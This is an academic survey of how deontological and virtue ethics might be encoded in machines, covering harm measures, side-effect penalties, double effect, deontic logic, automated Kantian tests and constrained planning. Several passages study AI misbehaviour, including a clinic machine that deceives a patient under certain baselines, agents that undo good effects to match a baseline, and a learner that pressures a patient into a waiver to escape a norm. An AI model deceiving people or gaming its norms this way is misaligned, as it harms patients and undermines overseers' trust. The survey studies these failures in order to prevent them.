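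Rosen and colleagues compared random play with four training methods. One used only the reward for reaching a goal, and another subtracted a weighted moral cost from that reward. The other two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, maximised the reward while trying to keep the total moral cost below a ceiling. The weighted penalty won in all 14 combinations of scenario and moral ranking that they report. For the world with the lever and the bystander, with priority for not pushing, the scores were:

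| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | 0.931 |
| CPO (ceiling) | 0.704 |
| Random play | 0.467 |
| Task reward only | 0.413 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (ceiling) | 0.347 |

PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random play in 13 of the 14 combinations. This doesn't show that penalties encode duties better than constraints do. The penalty and the final score use the same weights, so the penalty method was trained on something close to the test. The methods with a ceiling gain nothing by reducing the moral cost further once they are below it. They also had one ceiling for all the norms combined, and Rosen and colleagues didn't test an algorithm with true lexical priority.

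A high score can also be uninformative. In a scenario where the agent could sacrifice itself, random play scored 0.955, higher than both methods with a ceiling. The moral cost used in training also has a gap that a deontologist would notice, because it counts only the first violation of a norm such as "do not push" in each episode. After pushing one person, the agent can push another with no further penalty under that norm, although any extra deaths still count under the lower norm.

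## Encoding the difference between doing and allowing harm

A designer who forbids a machine to kill must also specify which deaths count as killings by the machine. The grid worlds in MoralityGym record which deaths come from a push, but real outcomes are not labelled this way. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% survive, so a machine that maximises survival ranks them equally. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

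### Comparing with what would have happened

A machine needs a causal model to represent the difference between doing and allowing harm. The model lists the variables in a situation and has an equation that calculates each one's value from its causes. Some of the causes are background facts that nobody observes, such as a patient's genes. To work out what would have happened under a different action, the machine uses what did happen to narrow down the background facts, then changes the action and recalculates. The result is called a counterfactual.

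Richens and colleagues give the patients three independent background traits. Half are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Patients who die after treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, so they would have died untreated. Those who die after treatment 2 are allergic, but half of them are robust and would have lived without treatment.

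The harm of an action is then the amount by which a person would have been better off under some default action, averaged over the background facts:

harm = average of max(0, welfare under the default − welfare under the action)

Benefit is the same formula with the two welfare terms swapped. If survival counts as 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected welfare, here 0.3 for both, so a machine that maximises expected welfare ranks the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues instead have the machine maximise expected welfare minus λ times the harm, which favours treatment 1 for any positive λ.

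Scoring a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1 can replace the causal model only as long as treatment 2 is the one that kills. Suppose that in a new group of patients, treatment 1 kills some people through allergy and treatment 2 merely fails to help some, with survival still at 80% for both. The machine will keep choosing treatment 1, and retraining won't change that because the survival rates are the same as before.

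Richens and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would give at least as much expected welfare with less harm. For any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a strictly harmful action maximise that objective. This holds as long as the person's welfare depends to some extent on the outcome and there are at least two alternatives to the default. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are. A strictly harmful action never maximises an objective that subtracts λ times the harm from welfare.

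Penalising risk is no substitute for penalising harm either. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however heavy the penalty. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it instead, because it treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower.

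They also applied the measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ set to 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. Near the maximum, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up 2% of the effect. "Harm" here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. The utility doesn't include side effects, which are a common reason for lowering a dose.

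The weak point of the approach is that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial would show that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment. Those figures are compatible with either treatment harming between 0 and 20% of its patients. The difference between harm rates of 0 and 10% comes entirely from the assumed model.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an auditor who observes an AI's behaviour can only put bounds on how much harm the AI believes it causes, even if the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions. This is because different internal models would produce the same behaviour.

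### Causing an outcome below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They take "caused" from Halpern's earlier work on causation. An action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different under the alternative, where the modeller may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. Holding facts fixed helps when something else was about to do the same damage. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to kill everyone. Simply comparing what happens with and without the bomb shows no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway.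 But if the modeller holds fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill them, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

Richens and colleagues can get the same verdict from a second version of their measure, which counts only some of the causal paths from an action to a person's welfare. Here it would leave out the bomb's effect on what the rebels did. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller pick whichever paths give the desired answer. Two cases that Richens and colleagues discuss illustrate the objection. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob because someone is about to torture him to death. Intuitively the theft harms Bob and the shot doesn't, yet the two cases have the same causal model. Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but all the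 effects of the shot, because preventing the torture was Alice's reason for firing.

Holding facts fixed can also make the definition count harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who could swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If the modeller holds fixed the fact that the sharpshooter watching for a rescue never fired, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition then implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

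The two definitions also give different figures for the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) set the default at being cured and consider every alternative. Under their definition, treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it causes all the deaths that follow it. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and four fifths of them would have survived on treatment 2. Leaving everyone untreated harms 46%, because one drug or the other would have saved 92% of those who die.

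| Choice | Harm measured from no treatment | Harm measured from being cured |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues think the left-hand column is unacceptable because a clinic that treated nobody would harm nobody, and so would rank above treatment 2. That is true for a machine that only minimises harm, but one that subtracts λ times the harm from welfare would still choose treatment 2 over no treatment unless λ were above 3. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures harm against a placebo, and that people would call treatment 1 less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. The right-hand column has a more basic problem for anyone who wants to encode the difference between doing and allowing, because it makes doing nothing the most harmful choice.

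Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a collision that would have injured him much more. Under their stricter definition of harm, an action doesn't harm someone if the alternative would have turned out worse, so the manufacturer could argue that the car didn't harm Bob. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have avoided both the fence and the collision. If he is right and the model includes "alert the driver" as an option, the car harmed him under the stricter definition.

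### What the baseline decides

In the clinic, Ana, Ben and Carla each have a welfare of 3 when they don't get the drug, so all three would presumably be at 3 if the machine gave it to nobody. The table shows the total harm to the three patients, measured from each of four baselines, and the machine's choice when it subtracts twice that harm from total felt welfare.

| Baseline | KEEP | SPLIT | LIE | Choice |
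|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 0 | 3 | 6 | KEEP |
| SPLIT | 4 | 0 | 3 | SPLIT |
| LIE | 11 | 7 | 0 | LIE |
| Nobody gets the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | LIE |

A designer who thinks the promise made the drug Ana's will measure from KEEP, while one who thinks the three patients have equal claims will measure from SPLIT. In both cases the machine chooses the baseline option if λ is high enough, which means above 5/6 for KEEP and above 4/3 for SPLIT. If the baseline is that nobody gets the drug, the machine lies whatever λ is, because Ana loses nothing relative to that baseline.

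A default level of welfare raises the same problem. With a default of 9 for Ana and 3 for the others, the definition in *Quantifying Harm* again gives harms of 0, 3 and 6. With a default of 9 for everyone, the harms are 11 for KEEP, 10 for SPLIT and 6 for LIE, so the machine lies to minimise harm.

The default can depend on what a patient is used to. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable at a welfare of 0.5 with surgery that restores full health, a welfare of 1, but kills the patient with a small probability p. If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and the surgery does p. If the patient has been on the medicine for years and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery does 0.5p, so a machine that minimises harm will never choose surgery.

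They also consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They say that if everyone's default is their current state of health, the hospital harms Billy by taking his organs and harms nobody by sparing him. But without the organs the five will die, which is worse than their current state, and taking the organs would have prevented their deaths. On the definition as written, then, sparing Billy harms all five. The definition gives the intended verdict only if the default for the five is dying of their illness. Because it counts omissions as causes, only the choice of default distinguishes killing Billy from letting the five die.

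### Doing nothing as the baseline

Reinforcement learning researchers started using baselines to solve a different problem. They wanted a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking vases, and without anyone listing every object it shouldn't break. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and compare three baselines in small grid worlds.

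One baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if nothing else changes the world, but other people do. For example, in a restaurant with a conveyor belt, a dish of sushi is on its way to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the customer. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A medical machine with this penalty could have a reason to cure a patient and then undo the cure.

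The third baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. Each effect is then penalized once, when the agent produces it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a good effect. But comparing states only one step later would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the world forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further in either case, and compare the two over time.

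The penalty also needs a measure of distance from the baseline. If the measure is only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent's action has made harder to reach. In their tests, this measure combined with the step-by-step baseline avoided all the failures above. They describe avoiding these failures as a bare minimum, since other bad incentives may exist.

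### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The case of Alice's shot suggested that the verdict can depend on why someone acts. The doctrine of double effect makes this explicit. It permits some acts that cause harm, but only if the harm is a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write it in a formal logic that can express what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. An act passes if:

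- the act is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set margin;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They add that the agent should wish it were not in the situation, but they leave that condition out of the program because it is hard to compute.

To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If the program deletes the statements about that person, the switch still diverts the trolley and the two still survive, so the death is a side effect and the act passes. In the other version, the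 agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. Once the statements about that person are deleted, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so the death is a means and the act fails. Both versions get the same result on every other condition.

To test whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the program deletes the person harmed rather than only their death. This deals with an old difficulty for the doctrine of double effect, which is that someone who pushes a person onto the track could claim to need only the body there and to be glad if the person survived. But the test goes wrong when the harm and the benefit involve the same person. Suppose a drug cures a patient and also makes them nauseous. Without the patient there is no cure, so the nausea counts as a means and the program should reject the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the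 definition is less intuitive when two effects share an object.

In the clinic example, the test permits LIE unless the designer has already listed lying as forbidden. If the program deletes Ana, the machine can still give the drug to Ben and Carla, so neither her loss nor deceiving her counts as a means. Deleting Ana also deletes her objection, so the test doesn't count the deception as a means of preventing that objection, though one could argue that it is. The benefits to Ben and Carla also exceed Ana's loss, which the machine need not intend.

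Intentions are also hard to find in a trained system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine of double effect. An agent's utility function doesn't reveal its intentions either, since the agent may assign a high value to something but not aim at it because it has no hope of achieving it. Their method therefore works only on systems that reveal what they intend. One can ask a system to state its intentions, but the check then relies on the system's honesty.

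Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel built double effect into HERA, a software library that lets a robot check an action against several ethical principles using a causal model. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) say that work led by Lindner also applies a "do no harm" principle. The two principles can conflict, since double effect permits switching the trolley but a rule against causing any death forbids it.

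### Failing to act when there is a duty

People who think doing harm is worse than allowing it usually make an exception for those with a duty to help. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who ignores guidelines requiring treatment 1 with a passer-by who has no duty of care. Each does nothing and the patient dies. The doctor's default action is treatment 1, so the expected harm of not treating, before the outcome is known, is 0.3, because 30% of patients would die untreated but survive with treatment 1. The passer-by's default is to do nothing, so the harm is zero. Most people would want this result, but the measure produces it only because someone has already decided who had a duty of care.

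Measuring harm against a default level of welfare makes it harder to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Suppose a doctor and a passer-by are in the same room and either could save a patient. If the default is survival, both harm the patient by doing nothing, and if it is death, neither does. To treat them differently, the designer would have to use a different default for each, but Beckers and colleagues attach the default to the person who suffers the harm.

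A side-effect penalty measured step by step compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so a nursing robot that watches a drip run dry incurs no penalty. If the robot lifts a patient and then goes limp, the penalty applies to the lift, because its effects are forecast as if the robot will do nothing next and the patient will fall. Dropping the patient then adds no further penalty. A designer could replace "do nothing" with a policy that carries out the robot's duties, such as refilling drips and holding on to patients, but would first have to write that policy.

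The doctrine of double effect tests whether an act is permissible, so any duty to act has to come from elsewhere. In the trolley simulations, the program intends to save the two people only because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord coded an obligation to save them. When the only way to save them is to push someone in front of the trolley, the obligation still holds but pushing fails the test, and the doctrine's conditions don't determine what the machine should do instead.

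## Writing duties as logical rules

Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, gives a programmer exact rules for what follows from a set of duties, even when the duties conflict, as they did in the trolley simulations. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* dates the field from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

The basic operator is O, so that Op means "it ought to be that p". An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it isn't forbidden. Standard deontic logic has three main principles, in which "p → q" means "if p then q":

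- If p is a logical truth, then Op.
- If O(p → q) and Op, then Oq.
- If Op, then it is not the case that O(not p). Logicians call this axiom D.

*Deontic Logic* questions the principle that every logical truth is obligatory, because it is hard to see how a logical truth could be anyone's duty. The principle does little harm if O stands for whatever follows from a system of norms, since a logical truth follows from anything.

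Axiom D is more troublesome. In the earlier example, the machine has promised its only dose to both Ana and Ben. It ought to give the dose to Ben, but also to Ana, which means not giving it to Ben. Under axiom D these duties contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the machine could also derive a duty to pour the dose away. Removing the axiom doesn't help, because a single conflict still makes everything obligatory under the other two principles.

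### What the machine owes after a lie

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to duties that arise only because someone has broken another duty. Suppose the machine has lied to Ana and now owes her the truth. The following statements all seem to be true:

1. The machine ought not to lie.
2. It ought to be that if the machine doesn't lie, it doesn't confess to lying.
3. If the machine lies, it ought to confess.
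4. The machine lies.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that it ought not to confess, and 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. Axiom D makes this a contradiction, although the four statements sound consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reviews the possible repairs, using a parallel case of a broken promise and an apology.

Rewording the statements doesn't work. If statement 3 becomes "it ought to be that if the machine lies, it confesses", it follows from statement 1 alone. So does "it ought to be that if the machine lies, it lies again", because an ideal world contains no lies and both conditionals are trivially true there.

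A better repair is to make conditional duties basic, so that O(q / p) means that q is obligatory given p. One interpretation ranks the possible outcomes and counts q as obligatory given p if q is true in the best outcomes where p is true. Leaving false confessions aside, the machine's outcomes from best to worst are no lie, a lie followed by a confession, and a lie with no confession. This ranking gives two duties that don't conflict. The machine ought not to lie, because the best outcome overall contains no lie. Given a lie, it ought to confess, because the best outcome that contains a lie also contains a confession.

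The designer still has to decide when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. In a logic that Carmo and Jones published in 2002, this happens once the condition is fixed, and an agent's own decisions can fix it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can't get rid of a duty just by deciding to break it. Under their logic, a machine that had decided to lie to Ana but had not yet spoken to her would have an actual duty to confess and only an "ideal" duty to be honest. A designer could avoid this problem by treating only past events as fixed.

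Another repair uses defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them. In Bonevac's 1998 version, conclusions from what has actually happened take priority over conclusions from what ought to have happened, so the machine concludes only that it should confess. Such a logic may not distinguish a defeated duty from a violated one, according to the encyclopedia. If Ana is playing a bluffing game with the machine, the game defeats the machine's duty not to deceive her, and the machine owes her nothing afterwards. If the machine lies about her drug, the duty still stands and the machine has violated it.

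The parcel robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* uses defeasible rules modelled on the philosopher John Horty's work. If the moral judge teaches it to rank rescuing above not pushing, it may push one person off the bridge to reach another. The thesis calls this arguably justifiable, but most deontologists would probably reject that ranking.

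### Testing a maxim with a theorem prover

These logics work out what follows from a list of duties, but someone has to supply the list. Kant offered a test for generating it: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, represents it as a triple of circumstances, act and goal. In one example, the circumstances are being short of money, the act is a false promise to repay a loan, and the goal is quick cash. The test then takes four steps:

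- An agent wills a maxim if the agent does the act whenever the circumstances hold.
- A maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- A maxim fails to universalise if it would be ineffective when everyone willed it.
- Acting on a maxim that fails to universalise is prohibited.

The test, which follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, is whether an act would still achieve its goal if everyone did it, not whether it would still be possible. In one of Singh's examples, a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Every mother could do the same, so the act would still be possible. But if they all did, her own mother might have killed her as an infant, which would undermine her goal.

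Singh wrote the test in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them, on top of an existing version of Carmo and Jones's logic. A companion program that looks for counterexamples showed that Kant's rule doesn't already follow from that logic and that adding it causes no contradiction. The rule is consistent with the logic only because Singh excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

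As a test case, Singh defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes for a goal that requires someone to believe it. Singh also assumes that nobody would believe a given falsehood if everyone uttered it. The goal would then fail if everyone lied, and Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited. A joke may also be knowingly false, but its goal doesn't require anyone to believe it, and Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

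A harder case is lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Critics say that Kant's test forbids the lie, because murderers would stop believing such answers if everyone gave them. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is concealing his purpose and thinks you don't know it, so the lie would still work. Singh gives Isabelle three assumptions taken from this argument, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. This matches Korsgaard's verdict, but the proof doesn't use any of the three assumptions, so it doesn't reproduce her reason for it. According to a comment in the code, the assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition.

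Singh also checked the encoding against eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The encoding passed all eight tests, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two and the underlying logic alone passed none. Singh ran these tests while developing the encoding, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of its quality than it appears.

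Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, test the agent's reasons instead of its goal. The agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while those reasons still applied. Suppose someone steals a watch because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Whether shops would do this is a factual question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. Using an ambulance's siren on every trip also fails the test if other drivers would then start to ignore sirens.

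*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) applies the same principle to lying. If everyone with the liar's reasons lied, those reasons would no longer justify the lie. One of the clinic machine's reasons for lying might be that Ana will believe it. If every clinic's machine lied whenever lying would help more patients, patients would presumably stop believing what machines told them about their drugs.

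### How the description decides the verdict

Suppose the clinic's designer writes the machine's goal as "that Ana believes there is no drug for her". Singh's proof then prohibits LIE. But the designer could instead write the goal as "that Ben and Carla recover". The machine controls the drug and can treat them whether or not Ana believes what it tells her. On Singh's definitions, a falsehood whose goal doesn't require belief is a joke, so telling Ana the same falsehood becomes permissible.

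The circumstances are just as easy to manipulate. Singh acknowledges that a maxim of lying for money passes the test if its circumstances include being called John Doe, because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. A bad description can also condemn something harmless. If every man married a man, reproduction would stop, so critics worry that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man. Kantians reply that the maxim is to marry the person one loves, which everyone could do without this problem.

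Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. The thief's reasons must refer to an item in a shop, because the thief's justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. This excludes John Doe's maxim unless he thinks his name justifies lying. The requirement is hard to enforce on a trained system, whose reasons are as hard to discover as the intentions that the doctrine of double effect depends on. Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, adds that exceptions belong in the stated reasons, which makes defeasible logic unnecessary. That keeps the logic simple, but someone has to think of the exceptions before the machine is tested on them.

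Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to prevent tailoring, so a maxim consists only of an act and a purpose. The encoding permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save their life, without needing an exception to a rule against harm. It forbids murdering a rival to get a job, and it forbids gaining leisure by never helping anyone. The proof about helping assumes that no rational agent can stay alive without help. Olson supports this premise by pointing out that people need care as infants and doctors when they are ill. Those are human needs, so it isn't obvious that the premise holds for a machine.

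The machine still needs a description of the act. Olson concedes that if "murder" is described as "destroying a collection of cells", which is also true, the maxim may pass. A maxim can also pass because the machine lacks knowledge. This logic permits a maxim if the machine can't derive a contradiction from it, and with fewer facts the machine can derive fewer contradictions. A machine that doesn't know that false promises destroy trust will therefore permit them.

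### From rules to a plan of action

A car that can prove an act is prohibited still needs a way to choose what to do. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes the task as a Markov decision process and the ethical theory as a separate test that each policy passes or fails. The machine then looks for the best policy that passes. Unlike a filter that checks one action at a time, this method can avoid routes that lead to a point where every option is forbidden. If no policy passes, the developer has to reconsider the task or the test.

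They encode three theories:

- **Divine command theory**, on which right and wrong depend on what God commands, becomes a list of forbidden states. The policy may never take an action with any chance of leading to one.
- **Prima facie duties**, which W. D. Ross introduced as duties that can conflict, become penalties for neglecting each duty. The expected total must not exceed a set tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics** becomes a set of demonstrations by a moral exemplar. In each state, the policy must take an action that the exemplar took in that state.

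A solver can handle all three efficiently because each can be written as a linear constraint on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Svegliato and colleagues expect that utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear constraints, and they leave both for later work.

They define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of value, across all states, from choosing the best policy that passes instead of the best policy overall. They measured it on three simulated car trips through a city. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it, and it met heavy pedestrian traffic on a fifth of roads. The figures are percentages of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

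| Theory | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | no speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Divine command | also slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance of 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance of 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Virtue ethics | cautious exemplar | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Virtue ethics | also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

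In these results, the settings affect the price more than the theory does. The stricter divine command and the cautious exemplar have prices identical to the second decimal place because both let the car drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and 10 mph below it in heavy traffic, but no faster. Two theories that philosophers consider very different thus become the same speed rule. On the second trip, the price of virtue ethics rises from 22% to 94% when the exemplar also avoids highways and places such as the school.

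The encoding of prima facie duties is the least faithful. Ross held that a duty gives way to a weightier duty, but this encoding lets a duty give way to a faster journey as long as the total penalty stays within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road simply because its total penalty will still be within the limit.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a car follow some moral requirements, once by changing its reward function and once by specifying prima facie duties. Every policy developed with the duties was optimal and met the requirements, while most of those developed with the reward function were too slow or broke the requirements. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the duties and 45 with the reward function. But one of the requirements was that certain violations happen at most once on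 average, which is the kind of limit that a tolerance expresses. A requirement in another form might have been harder to encode.

### Norms that stakeholders can argue about

In the approaches described so far, a single designer writes the rules. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), lets several parties dispute when a rule applies. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, combines a learner that pursues reward, like Pinocchio, with an adviser modelled on Jiminy Cricket. The adviser contains an "avatar" for each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law, because the stakeholders themselves couldn't debate every decision in real time.

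The avatars make arguments that can attack one another, and an argument stands if every argument attacking it is defeated. Suppose the clinic's machine has a norm against deceiving patients. The hospital's avatar argues that the norm doesn't apply to Ana because she once asked not to hear bad news. Her family's avatar replies that she has withdrawn the request. No other argument attacks this reply, so it defeats the hospital's argument and the norm applies again.

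Alcaraz's definitions also distinguish failing to comply with a norm from violating it, a distinction that Bonevac's logic may lack. If an exception has defeated a norm, the learner can fail to comply with it without violating it, and only violations count against the learner. For each action, the learner estimates the expected reward and the expected number of violations separately. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If no action meets the threshold, it considers only those with the fewest expected violations, so it always has an action to choose. This method comes from earlier work by Neufeld, and Alcaraz tests the combined system on a simulated taxi.

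Exceptions create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A learner that isn't penalized for ignoring a defeated norm has an incentive to trigger the exception that defeats it. If the clinic's machine may withhold the truth from patients who have waived their right to hear it, it could learn to pressure Ana into signing a waiver. Alcaraz proposes ways to limit this in training and doubts that drafting the rules more carefully would be enough, since programmers have often overlooked flaws in their own designs.

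### Proof, judgment and degree

Anyone can inspect the reasoning behind a rule-based verdict. Isabelle lists the facts behind each proof, so a reader can tell that the permission to lie to the murderer doesn't rest on Korsgaard's argument. Singh contrasts this with Delphi, a neural network trained on people's moral judgments. An early version produced the verdict that the user should commit genocide if doing so made everyone happy, and nobody could trace why. But inspection can discourage people from contributing. Alcaraz notes that a manufacturer may not want its avatar to reveal how a product works or what agreements it has made with others.

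A proof also covers only the description it starts from. Singh imagines a military drone considering an attack on a weapons factory. Singh's maxim for the drone gives the circumstances as a war, the goal as ending that war quickly, and the act as bombing a factory beside a hospital. A person or another program has to decide that the hospital belongs in the description of the act. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment, so the logic reduces the judgment people must supply but may not eliminate it.

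Rules of this kind also express degrees poorly. Olson's proof about false promises assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. A single false promise then destroys the trust it relies on, so the contradiction arises without any appeal to a universal law. Olson plans to add terms such as "few" and "most", because real promising survives occasional breaches.

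Kim and colleagues have a similar difficulty with a driver who must brake hard to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. Under their principle of respect for autonomy, an agent may not adopt a plan that it must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. Failing to brake violates the principle because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking is allowed because the car behind might still stop in time. The driver should therefore brake whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 99%, and however many people are in the car behind.

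## Encoding virtue as traits, exemplars or dispositions

Logical rules apply to one act at a time. Virtue ethicists also evaluate the character an act comes from, so they can infer little from a single choice. If the clinic's machine picks KEEP today, it may be honest, or it may have calculated that lying to Ana wouldn't be worthwhile.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that, for Aristotle, a virtuous person has the right feelings as well as the right conduct, and acts for the right reasons. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) quotes conditions for having a virtue from the philosopher Mark Alfano. Other things being equal, someone who has a virtue now will still have it later, and will in most contexts respond to the reasons that virtue is sensitive to.

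Virtuous people also need practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle thought the young lacked it because it comes from experience. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) gives the example of an elderly woman boarding a full bus. Deciding to offer her a seat is easy, but a passenger has to notice her first. A machine that scores a list of options skips this step, because someone has already picked out the options and the facts that matter.

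### A reward for each trait

A designer can give a machine points for showing a trait, perhaps using a classifier trained on trait labels like those in ETHICS. In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) reward traits in a simulated board game about a couple. Each player receives random targets for some of six traits, such as +5 for sincerity. In each of 100 scenes, each player chooses one of three options, which can raise or lower their traits by 1. A player earns a point for each step towards a target and loses one for each step away. Both players also need to reach 30 in relationship satisfaction, which tends to rise when they choose the same option.

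Some targets are negative, so a player whose target for gentleness is −3 earns points by becoming rougher. Vishwanath and Omlin defend their use of the word "virtue" by citing the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that different social practices have different virtues. His view could explain why chess players need competitive intensity and nurses need compassion, but it hardly explains how drawing a target at random could make roughness a virtue.

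Aristotle held that a virtue lies between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. A reward that always rises with frankness would teach a machine to tell patients everything, including what they had asked not to hear. The designer could instead reward closeness to a middle level of frankness, but the right level differs between a frightened patient and a colleague checking a dose. Someone with practical wisdom would have to set the level for each situation.

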